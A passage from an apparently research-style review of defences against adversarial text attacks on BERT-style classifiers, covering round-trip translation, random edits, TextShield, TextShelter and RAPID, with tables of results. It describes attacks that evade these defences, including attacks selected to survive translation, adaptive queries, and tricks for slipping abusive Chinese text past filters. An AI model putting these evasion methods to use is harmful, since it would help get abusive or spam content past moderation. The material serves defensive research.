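Wang, Bao and colleagues, who include the developers of ADFAR, compared round-trip translation with three other random edits on SST-2 film reviews. One replaced 25% of the words with random synonyms, one inserted neutral adverbs before verbs, and one replaced part of the sentence with text predicted by a masked language model. They ran a spelling checker before every edit. The attacks included SCPN, which rewrites a whole sentence in a different grammatical form.

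They applied each edit first to saved attack texts and then inside the attack, so that the attacker saw the classifier's output on the edited text. The table gives BERT's accuracy for three of the edits.

| Attack | No defence | Adverb, after | Synonyms, after | Translation, after | Synonyms, during | Translation, during |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 89.5% | 90.5% | 91.5% | 90.5% | 91.5% |
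| DeepWordBug | 19.8% | 68.8% | 68.5% | 72.1% | 63.6% | 58.0% |
| TextFooler | 36.2% | 54.9% | 59.6% | 76.6% | 74.5% | 36.0% |
| BERT-Attack | 11.8% | 43.7% | 35.2% | 54.1% | 68.5% | 8.5% |
| SCPN | 71.8% | 82.8% | 81.8% | 81.9% | 80.8% | 72.8% |
| Average of attacks | 34.9% | 62.6% | 61.3% | 71.2% | 71.9% | 43.8% |

Wang, Bao and colleagues conclude that a single random edit invalidates over half of the adversarial examples. Translation worked best. The attacks lowered BERT's score by an average of 57.7 points, and translation restored 36.3 of them, or 63%. The other three edits each restored between 46% and 48%.

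The adverb result shows how easily a defence can raise accuracy on a static test. Inserting "newly" before a verb removes none of the attacker's words, yet accuracy under TextFooler rose by 18.7 points. The spelling checker may have contributed a little of that. Translation raised accuracy by 40.4 points, so perhaps half of its gain comes from rewording and the rest from simply perturbing texts that had only just crossed the decision boundary.

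Once the attacker could see the output on translated text, translation no longer helped against word substitution. Accuracy under TextFooler was 36.0%, compared with 36.2% with no defence, and accuracy under BERT-Attack was slightly worse than with no defence. With static attacks, translation raises overall accuracy only if TextFooler attacks make up more than about 2.7% of the texts. With adaptive attacks, it doesn't raise overall accuracy at any share, because it lowers accuracy on clean text without improving it on attacked text.

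Wang, Bao and colleagues attribute the weakness of round-trip translation to the translator being a second neural network, which the attacker can fool along with the classifier. That is true, but predictable output is probably another reason. Random synonyms, which differ every time, held up well in the same test, whereas a translator that returns its most probable output gives the attacker a steady score. The term "randomisation" fits translation only if the pivot language or the output varies between queries.

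They also tried an attacker who averages the scores of five randomly edited copies, a test missing from the ADFAR paper. Against their finished system, which uses random synonyms, this only lowered accuracy under TextFooler on SST-2 from 72.3% to 65.8%. Five copies is few, though, and Moon and colleagues' results suggest that averaging over more copies would help the attacker.

### Editing only the texts that look attacked

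Wang, Bao and colleagues dropped translation from that system but kept it in a related one, described in *Distinguishing Non-natural from Natural Adversarial Samples for More Robust Pre-trained Language Model* (2022). A BERT model first estimates the probability that a text has been altered. If the probability is below 0.5, the text goes to the classifier unchanged. Otherwise the system picks three of six edits at random, applies each to a separate copy of the text and averages the classifier's outputs. The six edits are translation, synonym swaps, masked-model suggestions, inserted adverbs, changes of tense, and contractions such as "don't". If the three edits are always different, translation is one of them half the time.

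When the attacker queried the whole system, accuracy on SST-2 was 73.3% under TextFooler and 65.2% under BERT-Attack, while clean accuracy stayed at 92.6%. Removing the detector and editing every text raised accuracy under attack by a further 5 to 7 points but lowered clean accuracy by 1 to 3. Given these ranges, using the detector gives higher overall accuracy than editing every text if attacks make up less than 12.5% of the texts in the least favourable case and less than 37.5% in the most favourable.

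A text that evades the detector never gets repaired. When TextFooler's texts had to stay below the detector's threshold, the attack's success rate against plain BERT on SST-2 dropped from 61.0% to 31.4%. BERT's accuracy was then about 64%, which is lower than the 73.3% that the full system achieved against an ordinary TextFooler search, so an attacker who aims to evade the detector may do better than one who simply queries the system. The same requirement reduced BERT-Attack's success rate much more, from 87.2% to 11.5%.

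Part of the clean accuracy also comes from training the classifier on edited texts. Clean accuracy drops by 0.5 to 1.5 points without that training, so someone who rents a classifier and can't retrain it doesn't get the full benefit.

### Translating damaged Chinese into clean Chinese

A translator can also learn to repair altered text directly, without a pivot language. *TextShield* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2020) trains one to turn altered Chinese back into the original Chinese. It shares only its name with the English system by Shen and colleagues.

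People who want to get abusive or pornographic comments past Chinese filters have plenty of tricks. They insert stray symbols, write a word in Latin letters, split a character into its parts, switch to the traditional form, or use a character that looks or sounds like the right one. Li, Du and colleagues wrote a program that imitates these six tricks and used it to make two million pairs of altered and original sentences for each task. The translator then learned to minimise

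L = −(average of log P(original | altered))

over the pairs. After translation, the classifier represents each character by its appearance and pronunciation as well as its meaning, so a look-alike that the translator missed may still resemble the original.

The table gives results for one of the two classifiers on abusive comments. The obfuscated comments came from real users, and those in this row had at most one altered word.

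| Measure | No defence | Translator alone | Translator and character features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 88% | 87% | 88% |
| Accuracy on users' obfuscated comments | 48.8% | 85.7% | 92.2% |
| Success rate of adaptive attack | 86.0% | 37.5% | 21.9% |

The attacker in the last row could query the whole system and make up to four changes. Comments made to fool the undefended classifier fooled the full system only 8.8% of the time, so letting the attacker adapt to the full system made the attack about two and a half times as successful. The defence still kept much more of its effect than in the round-trip test on SST-2.

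The most likely reason is that this translator was trained on millions of sentences altered by the same six tricks the attacker used, whereas an ordinary translator is not trained on attacks at all. That also makes the adaptive test easier than it looks, since the attacker had no unfamiliar tricks to try. The comments from real users are better evidence, although more than 98% of the real examples that Li, Du and colleagues examined fitted one of the six types.

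The translator did best on obvious damage, correcting over 60% of inserted symbols. It corrected fewer than 20% of the sound-alike characters in abusive comments and fewer than 30% in pornographic ones. A sound-alike is a real character in an ordinary sentence, much as a synonym is a real word, so these results provide little evidence about whether the method could reverse whole-word substitutions.

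### TextShelter: two corrections, then a trip through Chinese

The most detailed recent case is an English system that Chang, Gao and colleagues (2025) describe in *TextShelter*. It repairs each text in three steps:

1. **Look-alike characters.** The program checks every character against a list of ordinary letters, digits and punctuation. It replaces anything else, such as a Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin "a", with the letter it resembles.
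2. **Spelling.** A neural network extends the word recogniser by Pruthi and colleagues. It covers more words, has practised on errors in first and last letters, and uses word vectors that depend on the sentence.
3. **Translation.** The text makes one round trip through Chinese.

Translation comes last because typos cause translation errors. Order also mattered in a test of the older defences. On IMDb reviews with mixed attacks, one classifier reached 44.6% accuracy when the original word recogniser ran before DISP, but only 26.8% when it ran after.

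Chang and colleagues tested three older neural classifiers against misspellings and look-alikes, synonyms chosen by PWWS, and a mixture of both. The table shows their results averaged over the three classifiers.

| Dataset and attack | No defence | Retraining | Word recogniser | DISP | TextShelter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, characters | 43.9% | 56.4% | 72.9% | 58.2% | 78.9% |
| IMDb, synonyms | 17.2% | 48.6% | 32.1% | 36.3% | 67.4% |
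| IMDb, mixed | 9.4% | 55.7% | 24.4% | 26.9% | 67.7% |
| SST-2, characters | 52.7% | 63.0% | 62.8% | 52.1% | 70.1% |
| SST-2, synonyms | 47.3% | 56.4% | 51.3% | 54.9% | 66.5% |
| SST-2, mixed | 42.7% | 56.1% | 50.2% | 50.2% | 67.8% |
| AG News, characters | 22.1% | 51.5% | 79.9% | 80.3% | 83.7% |
| AG News, synonyms | 16.7% | 49.4% | 52.9% | 26.7% | 57.2% |
| AG News, mixed | 28.2% | 53.9% | 54.0% | 32.6% | 57.9% |

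TextShelter has the highest average in every row. On AG News, however, the word recogniser raised accuracy under PWWS, the synonym attack, from 16.7% to 52.9%, even though it only corrects spelling and PWWS doesn't misspell words. It presumably replaced rare synonyms that were missing from its vocabulary. TextShelter, with a full round trip, did only 4.3 points better. The mixed attack also did less damage on this dataset than synonyms alone, which is odd because it can make more kinds of changes.

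#### Which step does the work

Chang and colleagues also ran the steps separately and in combination, using one classifier, SST-2 and the mixed attack.

| Steps in use | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2% | 39.7% |
| Look-alikes | 83.2% | 40.1% |
| Spelling | 80.5% | 49.9% |
| Translation | 84.0% | 59.4% |
| Look-alikes and spelling | 80.5% | 50.1% |
| Look-alikes and translation | 84.0% | 60.7% |
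| Spelling and translation | 81.7% | 73.4% |
| All three | 81.7% | 75.2% |

Translation is the strongest single step. It adds 19.7 points and spelling correction adds 10.2. Together they add 33.7, which is more than the sum, perhaps because the translator does better once the typos are gone. Spelling correction caused the loss on clean text here, while translation alone raised clean accuracy by 0.8 points, which is small enough to be chance. The full system gains 35.5 points on attacked texts and loses about 1.6 on clean ones, so it improves overall accuracy only when attacks make up more than 4.2% of the texts.

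#### The headline gains

The paper's abstract gives an accuracy improvement of "up to 60%", while its introduction gives a maximum of 70.7% and an average of 30%, all in percentage points. The 70.7 comes from a single case, in which the synonym attack cut one classifier's accuracy on IMDb to 5.9% and TextShelter raised it to 76.6%.

The abstract's figure of 60 is harder to trace. It may refer to the 61.0 points the same classifier gained under the mixed attack, but another classifier gained 64.7 points under that attack. The 27 gains in the main results average 37.5 points, not 30. They range from 9.9 to 70.7 points, and that spread matters more than any of these numbers to a reader deciding whether to use the system.

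#### An attacker who didn't know

All of these tests were static, so no attacker knew about TextShelter. Chang and colleagues also report a "transfer" test, in which they took texts made to fool one classifier and gave them to a second classifier defended by TextShelter. At most 22.1% of the texts fooled it. But like Swenor and Kalita's test, this one didn't measure how many would have fooled the second classifier without the defense.

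No evidence from adaptive attacks therefore supports the claim that TextShelter can handle all forms of attack. In the SST-2 experiments by Wang, Bao and colleagues, translation seemed just as strong on saved texts but failed completely against TextFooler's live search. TextShelter's spelling step should still help against typos in a live attack, but there is no reason to expect its translation step to do much better against synonyms than theirs did.

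The choice of pivot language made a modest difference. Using mixed attacks on AG News, Chang and colleagues compared Chinese with two alternatives.

| Pivot | Clean accuracy (90.4% undefended) | Accuracy under attack (28.2% undefended) | Break-even share of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 89.5% | 58.9% | 2.8% |
| Chinese | 87.6% | 57.2% | 8.8% |
| Japanese | 85.9% | 55.4% | 14.3% |

Of the languages tested, Italian is the closest relative of English, and it did best on both measures, though its lead over Chinese under attack is small enough to be chance. The results don't show the advantage one might expect from a distant language, which would force more rewording and so remove more attacks. Chang and colleagues conclude that related languages preserve meaning better, but their system uses Chinese.

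### What a round trip does to meaning

Translation can change a lot of text while lowering clean accuracy by only a few points, because a classifier may still label a badly translated review correctly. To check whether meaning survived, Chang and colleagues compared texts before and after translation using BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts by their vectors and averages the similarities. The scores were between 91% and 93%, which they took to mean that translation barely affects meaning. But an average over words is a poor test of meaning, because losing one "not" can change what a long review means while nearly all of its words still match.

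Round-trip translation can also lower accuracy much more than it did in the tests by Wang, Bao and colleagues. *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023) translated texts into French and back to remove planted trigger phrases, which make a classifier return a label of the attacker's choice. Clean accuracy on SST-2 fell from 95.3% to 85.8%. Wang, Bao and colleagues lost only 1.1 points on the same dataset, so the choice of translator and its settings can matter more than the method itself. With a loss of 9.5 points, even their static gain against TextFooler would improve overall accuracy only if attacks made up at least 19% of the texts.

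#### Negation and sentiment

Negation is a danger for a sentiment classifier because one word can reverse the label. "I couldn't recommend this film more" is high praise, but a translation that drops "more" makes it a negative review. Qian, Orasan and colleagues (2023) examined emotional microblog posts translated between Chinese and English. *Beyond Semantics* (Wiśniewski and Czudy, 2026) reports their finding that Google Translate failed to preserve the emotion in more than half of the posts, mainly because of negation and words with several meanings. This is worrying for a defence that uses Chinese as its pivot, although emotional posts are harder to translate than most text.

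*Is it Great or Terrible?* (2020) cites earlier studies in which the sentiment of machine-translated text matched human labels only about 60% of the time. The translation systems in those studies are now old, and some of the mismatches may be errors by the programs that classified the sentiment.

Translation can also weaken sentiment without reversing it, as when "gorgeous" becomes "beautiful". Chang and colleagues scored one film review with VADER, which rates sentiment from −1 to +1. The review scored 0.96 originally and 0.65 after a synonym attack and TextShelter's repair. Such weakening matters more in a mixed review, where one strong word may decide the label. *Emotion Profiling in LLM-Based Literary Translation* (2026) found that machine translations of fiction differed most from human ones at the emotional peaks of the text.

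#### Emotion after a round trip

Wiśniewski and Czudy provide the most direct measurements of the errors that round-trip translation adds. They used three language models with 8 to 9 billion parameters to translate 7,386 Reddit comments, which people had labelled with 22 emotions, into five languages and back. They then compared how well classifiers trained on the original English recognised the emotions before and after translation. A victim classifier behind a round-trip defence would face similar input.

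Averaged over the five languages, the F1 score fell by between 2.9 and 4.9 points, depending on the translator, the prompt and the classifier. With the best combination, the loss was 1.3 points through Spanish and 4.0 through Polish. Scores for some emotions fell further. Even with that combination, the score for anger fell from 0.568 to between 0.457 and 0.486. In the worst combinations, the score fell by 21.8 points for desire, 17.5 for fear and 15.7 for anger. A filter for abusive comments depends heavily on recognising anger, so this loss would affect it more than a filter that sorts news by topic.

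Asking the models to preserve emotion and tone made little difference on average, but it changed individual comments a great deal. One comment translated through Polish came back as "I'm so nervous!" with the plain prompt and "I am so angry!" with the one that asked for emotion and tone. One model also refused to translate some offensive comments, which may also be a problem for other defences that translate by prompting a language model, such as the one in *Reformulation is All You Need* (2025).

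These losses are smaller than older work might suggest. Wiśniewski and Czudy cite a 2020 study by Troiano, Klinger and Padó that found a notable loss of emotion in round trips through German and Russian. The two studies used different texts, emotions and classifiers, so comparing them can't show how much translators have improved.

#### Names and idioms

None of these studies counts errors in names or idioms separately, so it is unclear how common they are. Chinese writes foreign names by sound, so "Catherine" and "Katharine" can become the same characters. Those characters don't preserve the original spelling, and for an obscure person the second translator will probably produce the more common one. This matters little for a sentiment classifier but could matter for one that sorts news by the people in it.

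Round-trip translation loses an idiom's meaning when the first translator takes it literally. If a reviewer complains that the lead actor "phoned it in", meaning that he made no effort, and the pivot text says that he made a telephone call, the complaint is lost before the second translation. A good translator will translate this idiom correctly, but new slang and fan jargon are more likely to be mistranslated. In one of Wiśniewski and Czudy's examples, a complaint about "mods", probably a forum's moderators, came back as one about "modifications".

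### Typos and newer translators

TextShelter corrects spelling before it translates because neural translators had a reputation for handling typos badly, which goes back to Belinkov and Bisk's 2018 paper *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, tested whether translators still had this problem. They damaged between 10% and 100% of the words in a set of sentences and used COMET, an automatic quality score, to measure how fast translation quality fell.

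The table gives their English-to-French results. The last three columns show the estimated COMET points each system would lose if every word contained that kind of typo. OPUS is a small model for a single language pair, NLLB covers about 200 languages, and Tower and GPT-3.5 are large language models.

| Translator | Score on clean text | Two letters swapped | One letter doubled | Neighbouring key hit |
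|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 87.7 | −71.0 | −47.4 | −73.4 |
| NLLB | 88.1 | −21.8 | −3.6 | −25.1 |
| Tower | 88.8 | −18.7 | −2.9 | −27.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.8 | −4.5 | −1.3 | −8.2 |

The four systems perform almost equally on clean text, so a developer who tested them only on that would miss the difference in robustness. Size alone doesn't explain this difference, since two multilingual models with 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters behaved very differently, and one was nearly as fragile as OPUS. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and its successors are presumably at least as robust, although Zhu and colleagues found that typos do affect some language models.

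Correcting spelling before translation helps less when the translator already handles misspellings well. Peters and Martins found that running a neural spelling corrector before OPUS raised its COMET score by more than 40 points when at least half of the words were damaged. NLLB and Tower gained less, and GPT-3.5 got slightly worse. On real Reddit posts, where only about 2% of the English words are misspelt, the same corrector improved 29.2% of Tower's translations and made 34.5% worse. A version of TextShelter with a modern translator might therefore do better without its spelling step, which was also the step that lowered clean accuracy on SST-2.

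A translator that copes with typos may still mishandle synonyms. Chang and colleagues argue that synonym swaps barely affect a translator, because the new word's vector is close to the old one's, and they support this with a few sentences in Google Translate. However, *Understanding and Enhancing the Use of Context for Machine Translation* (2021) found that translation models could make unexpected errors after tiny changes that left a sentence correct and meaningful. Those models are also old, but the finding suggests that an attacker could choose a synonym for its effect on the translator as well as on the classifier.

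### Which translator made the mistake

When a round trip returns the wrong text, either translation may have caused the error. In an example from Nguyen-Son and colleagues, a sentence about a banker began "Their actions" and came back from German beginning "Your actions". The German for "their" is *ihre* and the formal "your" is *Ihre*, but both are capitalized at the start of a sentence. The translation into German could therefore have been correct but ambiguous, with the error introduced in the translation back to English.

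Another error probably began in the translation into Polish. Wiśniewski and Czudy translated a comment into Polish and back, and got "Garden RIP" instead of "Sad RIP". The first translator seems to have left "sad" in English, and the second then translated it as the Polish word *sad*, which means "orchard". Two mistakes can also cancel out. If the second translator had copied "sad" as well, the English would have come back perfect even though the Polish was wrong.

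In *Generating Authentic Adversarial Examples beyond Meaning-preserving with Doubly Round-trip Translation*, Lai, Yang and colleagues (2022) faced this problem when they searched for texts that fool a particular translator. They couldn't tell from a failed round trip whether they had fooled that translator or the one on the way back, so they added a second round trip that starts in the other language. If a German text goes into English and returns to German nearly unchanged, the German-to-English translator probably handled it well, and the first trip's failure more likely came from the English-to-German step.

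A defender also needs to distinguish the two kinds of error, because their remedies differ. Correcting typos or using a more robust first translator can prevent the first kind. Neither will recover a difference in meaning that the pivot language doesn't mark, such as the one between "their" and "your" at the start of a German sentence. For that, the defender has to change the pivot language or give the second translator the original English as well.

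## Attacks selected to survive translation

Changing the pivot language may also disrupt an attacker who has prepared for the old one. In *Lost In Translation*, Bhandari and Chen measured how much the choice of pivot matters to attackers. They first tested how well round-trip translation stops six existing attacks, then altered three of them to get past it.

### Six attacks and three pivots

The six attacks were TextFooler, TextBugger, PWWS, DeepWordBug, BAE and the one by Kuleshov and colleagues. Bhandari and Chen sampled 1,000 short movie reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, ran each attack against a BERT classifier, and translated each successful attack text separately into Spanish, German and French and back. For each text, they counted how many of the three round trips changed the classifier's label. Reviews have only two possible labels, so a change from the wrong label restores the right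 one.

Averaged over the attacks, more than 66% of the texts were classified correctly again after a round trip through at least one language. TextFooler's texts survived translation least often and BAE's most often. That may be because BAE's substitutes need not be synonyms, so an accurate translation is unlikely to bring back the original word.

The paper's introduction describes the 66% as the attacks' average loss of performance, but a service with a single pivot would see a smaller effect. Suppose that each pivot restores half of the attacked texts. The share restored by at least one of them then depends on whether the pivots restore the same texts:

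| Invented case | At least one pivot | At least two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pivots restore the same texts | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Each pivot restores texts independently | 87.5% | 50% | 12.5% |

TextFooler's results lie between these cases. In another of the paper's tests, each pivot restored about 49% of TextFooler's texts. The share restored by at least one pivot must be above 66%, because TextFooler did worse than the average attack.

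Requiring more pivot languages to restore a text can only lower the figure, because any text restored by all three is also restored by at least one. Bhandari and Chen found this drop for all six attacks.

The service could restore 66% of the labels only if it knew which of the three translations to trust. A majority vote needs two of the three to give the correct label, so the 66% doesn't measure how well a vote would work. In both invented cases, a vote does no better than a single pivot. For a task with two labels, a three-way vote would restore the "at least two" share of attacked texts, which the paper shows only on a chart. The paper also doesn't test clean reviews, some of which a vote would mislabel.

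A service could instead raise an alarm whenever any round trip changes the label. This would catch the 66%, but the false alarm rate is unknown.

Some of the labels would probably have been restored without translation, since Wang, Bao and colleagues restored many just by inserting adverbs after a spelling check. *Lost In Translation* doesn't compare translation with a simple edit like this.

### Adding translation to the acceptance test

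Bhandari and Chen added a condition to the attack's usual checks. Write F for the classifier, y for the true label and B_ℓ(x′) for an altered text x′ after a round trip through language ℓ. The attack accepts x′ only if

F(B_ℓ(x′)) ≠ y, for every language ℓ that the attacker has chosen

The attack ranks the words as usual and tries up to 40 replacements for each. Among the candidates that meet the new condition, it keeps the one most similar to the original. The attacker must be able to run the translator but doesn't need to know how it works.

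In the toy review from the first section, an ordinary attack might replace "superb" with "exquisite", which is closer in meaning than "lovely", but a round trip could undo the change. "Lovely" is a common word that is likely to come back unchanged, so the altered attack would keep it.

In one of the paper's examples, the original review is "Exceptionally well acted by Diane Lane and Richard Gere". TextFooler replaced "well" with "opportune", which round-trip translation changed to "timely", and the label returned to positive. The altered attack used "better" instead, which translation left unchanged, and the label stayed negative.

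A candidate can also pass because the translator makes a mistake. In a review of an ice cream shop, the attacker did not change the words "saw the lights strung up and oldies coming from the speakers", but the round trip turned them into "saw the stiff, old lights coming from the loudspeakers". A mistake like this could help keep the label wrong, and the acceptance test would favour it because the test checks only the label.

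An attack that survives translation because it uses a common word with exact equivalents in many languages will probably survive other pivot languages too. If it survives because the translator made a mistake, a different translator probably won't repeat that mistake.

### What the extra condition costs the attacker

The table compares three attacks before and after the change. Relative success is the number of successful attacks after the change as a share of the number before it. Similarity is a sentence-encoder score with a maximum of 1.

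| Dataset and attack | Relative success | Words changed | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, TextFooler | 70.7% | 16.1% → 19.3% | 0.81 → 0.82 |
| Film reviews, TextBugger | 74.7% | 5.2% → 11.8% | 0.93 → 0.91 |
| Film reviews, PWWS | 69.4% | 11.6% → 15.2% | 0.85 → 0.83 |
| Yelp, TextFooler | 60.0% | 41.4% → 56.3% | 0.93 → 0.82 |
| Yelp, TextBugger | 71.4% | 34.6% → 34.6% | 0.93 → 0.94 |
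| Yelp, PWWS | 68.8% | 35.9% → 50.9% | 0.93 → 0.83 |

The attacks lose about 30% of their successes on average, but the altered search finds many texts that an ordinary search misses. On film reviews, fewer than 34% of the texts produced by the ordinary TextFooler attack can have survived round-trip translation through each of the three pivot languages. The altered attack's 70.7% is more than twice as many if its texts also had to survive all three, as seems likely.

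A more thorough attack than Bhandari and Chen's could probably do better. When Wang, Bao and colleagues placed a single round trip inside the attack, TextFooler's success rate barely fell. Their attacker saw the classifier's output on translated text at every stage, including when it ranked words. Bhandari and Chen's attack ranks words on the untranslated text and uses translation only to accept or reject candidates, so it may target the wrong words. It also has to find replacements that work for several languages at once. Bhandari and Chen found that more texts survive when the attack tries more replacements per word.

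On film reviews, the altered attacks change between 3 and 7 percentage points more of the words. The Yelp figures are hard to believe. If an attack replaces a share r of a text's distinct words with new ones, the overlap between the two vocabularies (the words they share divided by all the words in either) is

(1 − r) / (1 + r)

For the ordinary TextFooler attack on Yelp, replacing 41.4% of the words would give an overlap of about 0.41. The paper reports 0.81, which corresponds to replacing about 10% of the words. Either one of the two figures is wrong or they use different definitions.

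The similarity scores also appear to contain a copying error. For the altered TextFooler and PWWS attacks, the rows for Yelp and film reviews are identical except for two swapped digits in another measure, even though the two datasets contain different texts. Bhandari and Chen conclude that similarity hardly changes, and the film-review scores support this. But on Yelp, similarity falls by 0.11 and 0.10 for the same two attacks, if those rows really belong to Yelp.

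They also cite higher BLEU scores, which measure how many word sequences two texts share. But a text with more changed words should share fewer sequences with the original. The scores may therefore come from a different comparison, such as between each attacked text and its own translation.

### Survival guaranteed by the selection rule

Bhandari and Chen say that their method guarantees 100% robustness to round-trip translation in the attacker's chosen languages. This is a consequence of the selection rule, not an experimental result, because the attack discards every candidate that fails after translation. The 100% also excludes texts for which the attack found no acceptable candidate.

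The guarantee holds only if the service uses the same pivots, translator, translation settings and classifier as the attacker. The translator here was Opus-MT, a collection of small models that Peters and Martins later found unusually sensitive to typos. If the service replaces its translator, the attacker has to run the check again.

The paper is also unclear about what the attack returns. Its prose describes selecting candidates that survive translation, and its appendix lists each candidate separately from its translation, but the last step of the pseudocode stores the best translation as the finished adversarial example. The attacker has already checked the round trip that the service would apply to the candidate. If the attacker sends the translation instead, the service translates it a second time, and nobody has checked that result. The second round trip may change little, since text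 that already reads like a translation tends to be stable, but the example is no longer guaranteed to survive it.

The pseudocode also seems to remove failed translations one at a time, so, read literally, it would keep a candidate that survived only one of three languages. The prose implies that a candidate must survive all three.

### A language the attacker didn't check

A better test of the method uses a pivot language that was not used to select the texts. Bhandari and Chen ran TextFooler with translation checks in two languages, then translated the resulting texts through a third and back. The table appears to show the share of successful attack texts that still fooled the classifier after that last round trip.

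| Languages checked | New language | Ordinary TextFooler | Altered TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| French and German | Spanish | 50.6% | 72.9% |
| French and Spanish | German | 52.0% | 74.1% |
| German and Spanish | French | 50.8% | 67.0% |

The selected texts survive translation through the new language 16 to 22 points more often, so the method does more than exploit the quirks of particular language pairs. But the altered attack succeeds on fewer texts to begin with. Of 100 reviews on which ordinary TextFooler succeeds, about 51 would still fool the classifier after translation through a new language. If the altered attack succeeds on 71 of the same 100 and 71% of those survive, about 50 would. Checking two languages instead of three probably raises the altered attack's number slightly.

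When the attacker doesn't know the pivot language, selection makes each selected text more likely to work, but it doesn't produce many more texts that work. This would help a spammer who has many possible messages and wants to send one that gets through, but would do little for someone who needs to disguise a particular text.

The three languages are all European and related to English, and the same family of translators handled each one. Fewer attacks might survive translation through Japanese or with another company's translator, but Bhandari and Chen tried neither.

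### Random pivots

A service could exploit this uncertainty by choosing a pivot at random for each text. Suppose it has m languages, the attacker has checked c of them, and a share q of the selected texts survives any language the attacker hasn't checked. The share that gets through is then

(c + (m − c) · q) / m

With q at 71%, an attacker who has checked two of three languages gets 90% of the selected texts through, and one who has checked two of ten gets 77% through. Adding more languages never lowers this rate below q, unless the texts survive translation through the new languages less often than through the ones in this test.

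An attacker who knows the list of pivot languages can also check every one. This is the main weakness of random pivots compared with random synonyms, which can combine in too many ways to check. The averaging attack that Wang, Bao and colleagues tried against random synonyms lowered accuracy by at most 7.4 points on each of four datasets. They suggest that few altered sentences can survive random rewriting, so a limited search often misses the ones that do. This argument is weaker for a short list of pivots, because Bhandari and Chen's attack found many texts that met its translation condition.

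A longer list of languages helps only if the translator handles all of them well. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) reports that round-trip quality collapses for languages with little training data. Adding such languages would make attacks less predictable but also damage more clean texts.

Languages distant from English with plenty of data, such as Japanese, may be a better choice. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) uses Japanese as its pivot language because earlier work found that languages unrelated to English tend to give more varied paraphrases. More varied paraphrases should remove more of the attacker's words, but Chang and colleagues got slightly better results with Italian than with Japanese.

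### Other translators and sampled translations

Changing the translator removes the guarantee that the attack will survive. A better translator should make fewer mistakes for an attacker to exploit, but it may also preserve the attacker's words more faithfully, so it isn't necessarily a better defence. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (Frank and Afli, 2026) used a 27-billion-parameter language model to translate texts through randomly chosen languages, and 5.51% of them came back unchanged. Human raters gave the English round trips an average of 4.1 out of 5 for quality, which included preserving the meaning.

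That benchmark did not include an attacker, and oddly worded attack texts would probably change more often than ordinary ones. But if a round trip returns an attacked text unchanged, the classifier will make the same mistake. Frank and Afli also found that the random translations caused a small but statistically significant drop in the scores of models that turn English text into vectors.

A service could also sample its translations, so that the same text comes back with different wording each time. A text that fools the classifier once may then fail the next time. Suppose the attacker draws five translations of each candidate and keeps it only if all five fool the classifier. A text that survives 70% of translations passes this check 17% of the time, while one that survives 95% passes 77% of the time. The candidates that remain are therefore more reliable on average, but there are fewer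 of them, and the check requires five times as many translations.

No test from 2025 or 2026 seems to set a translation-aware attacker against a classifier protected by random pivots or sampled translations. *Reformulation is All You Need* tests a similar defence, which asks GPT-4o for a round-trip translation without fixing the pivot and combines the result with two other rewrites. But its attack texts were made against the undefended classifier. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* notes a similar gap for defences that randomly mask text or add noise to it and then restore it. Nobody has yet published an attack on these defences that works backwards through the restoring step, as attacks on comparable image defences do.

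The closest recent test of sampled rewriting used paraphrases instead of translations, and the classifiers were detectors of AI-written text. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) made five paraphrases of each document and scored those in place of the original. They measured the chance that a detector scores a random machine-written text above a random human-written one. For the detector Fast-DetectGPT, paraphrasing lowered this chance from 95% to 81% on unattacked texts and from 96% to 77% on texts that an attacker had already paraphrased.

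Rewriting failed here because the label depends on the wording. A paraphrase keeps the meaning but replaces the style that the detector uses to identify the author, and translation can do the same. In another test by Shill and Nandi, a detector set to flag 1% of human-written documents flagged 37% of them after round-trip translation. These results may have little bearing on sentiment classifiers, since a film review keeps its label as long as its opinion survives, but they show that round-trip translation cannot protect every kind of text classifier.

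## Repairing what the classifier sees instead of the wording

Round-trip translation rewords a text, which may or may not change the classifier's label. RAPID, the system Yang and Li present in *The Best Defense is Attack* (2023), changes the label deliberately. It treats the label of any suspicious text as false and swaps words until the classifier returns a different label. The resulting text may still contain every word the attacker inserted.

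### An unclear claim about earlier defences

Yang and Li sort earlier defences into three groups. Adversarial training retrains the classifier on attacked texts. "Feature reconstruction" works on the vectors that represent words; DISP, for example, estimates the vector of a missing word. "Context reconstruction" changes the text itself, and includes Pruthi and colleagues' misspelling recogniser, FGWS, masking and refilling, and Swenor and Kalita's random edits. The last two groups overlap, since DISP's last step also puts a new word into the text.

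They then claim that rewriting methods such as word substitution and translation "may fail to identify semantically repaired adversaries or introduce new malicious perturbations". The second problem is clear enough, because a defence can add its own errors, as round-trip translation does. But they never define a "semantically repaired adversary", which could mean two things.

An attacked text may already read naturally. The toy review that calls the acting "lovely" does, and so does the real review with "the same ancient killings". A rewriter that looks for rare or odd words changes nothing in either, so the classifier still gives the wrong label.

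It could also mean a text that the defence has made natural. Suppose the attacker used "exquisite", which gave the review a score of −2, and the rewriter replaced it with "lovely" instead of "excellent". The review now reads better than the attacker's version, but it scores −1, so the label is still wrong. The rewriter has also removed the odd word that might have alerted a detector or a human moderator.

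The word "repaired" suggests that the defence did the repairing, while "identify" suggests that the text was already repaired when it arrived. The phrase is even harder to interpret because Yang and Li explain in a footnote that "semantics" means the features a language model computes from a text, which are the numbers the classifier uses to choose a label. A text with properly repaired features would get the right label, so by that definition the phrase wouldn't describe a failure.

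Their only citation for the claim is Swenor and Kalita, whose paper doesn't support it under either interpretation. The paper doesn't test translation or examine how natural the attacked or defended reviews sound, and it reports that the defence worked. Swenor and Kalita argue that some attacks are hard to detect, but they give this as a reason for their approach, and their examples are attacks that tamper with a model's training data.

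A remark about settings comes closest to supporting this. They rejected larger values partly because these made "too many changes" to the input, but accuracy dropped sharply when they used more copies of each sentence, not when they made more edits per copy.

The claim is probably true all the same. The attacks that Bhandari and Chen selected to survive translation are much better evidence for it.

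### How RAPID works

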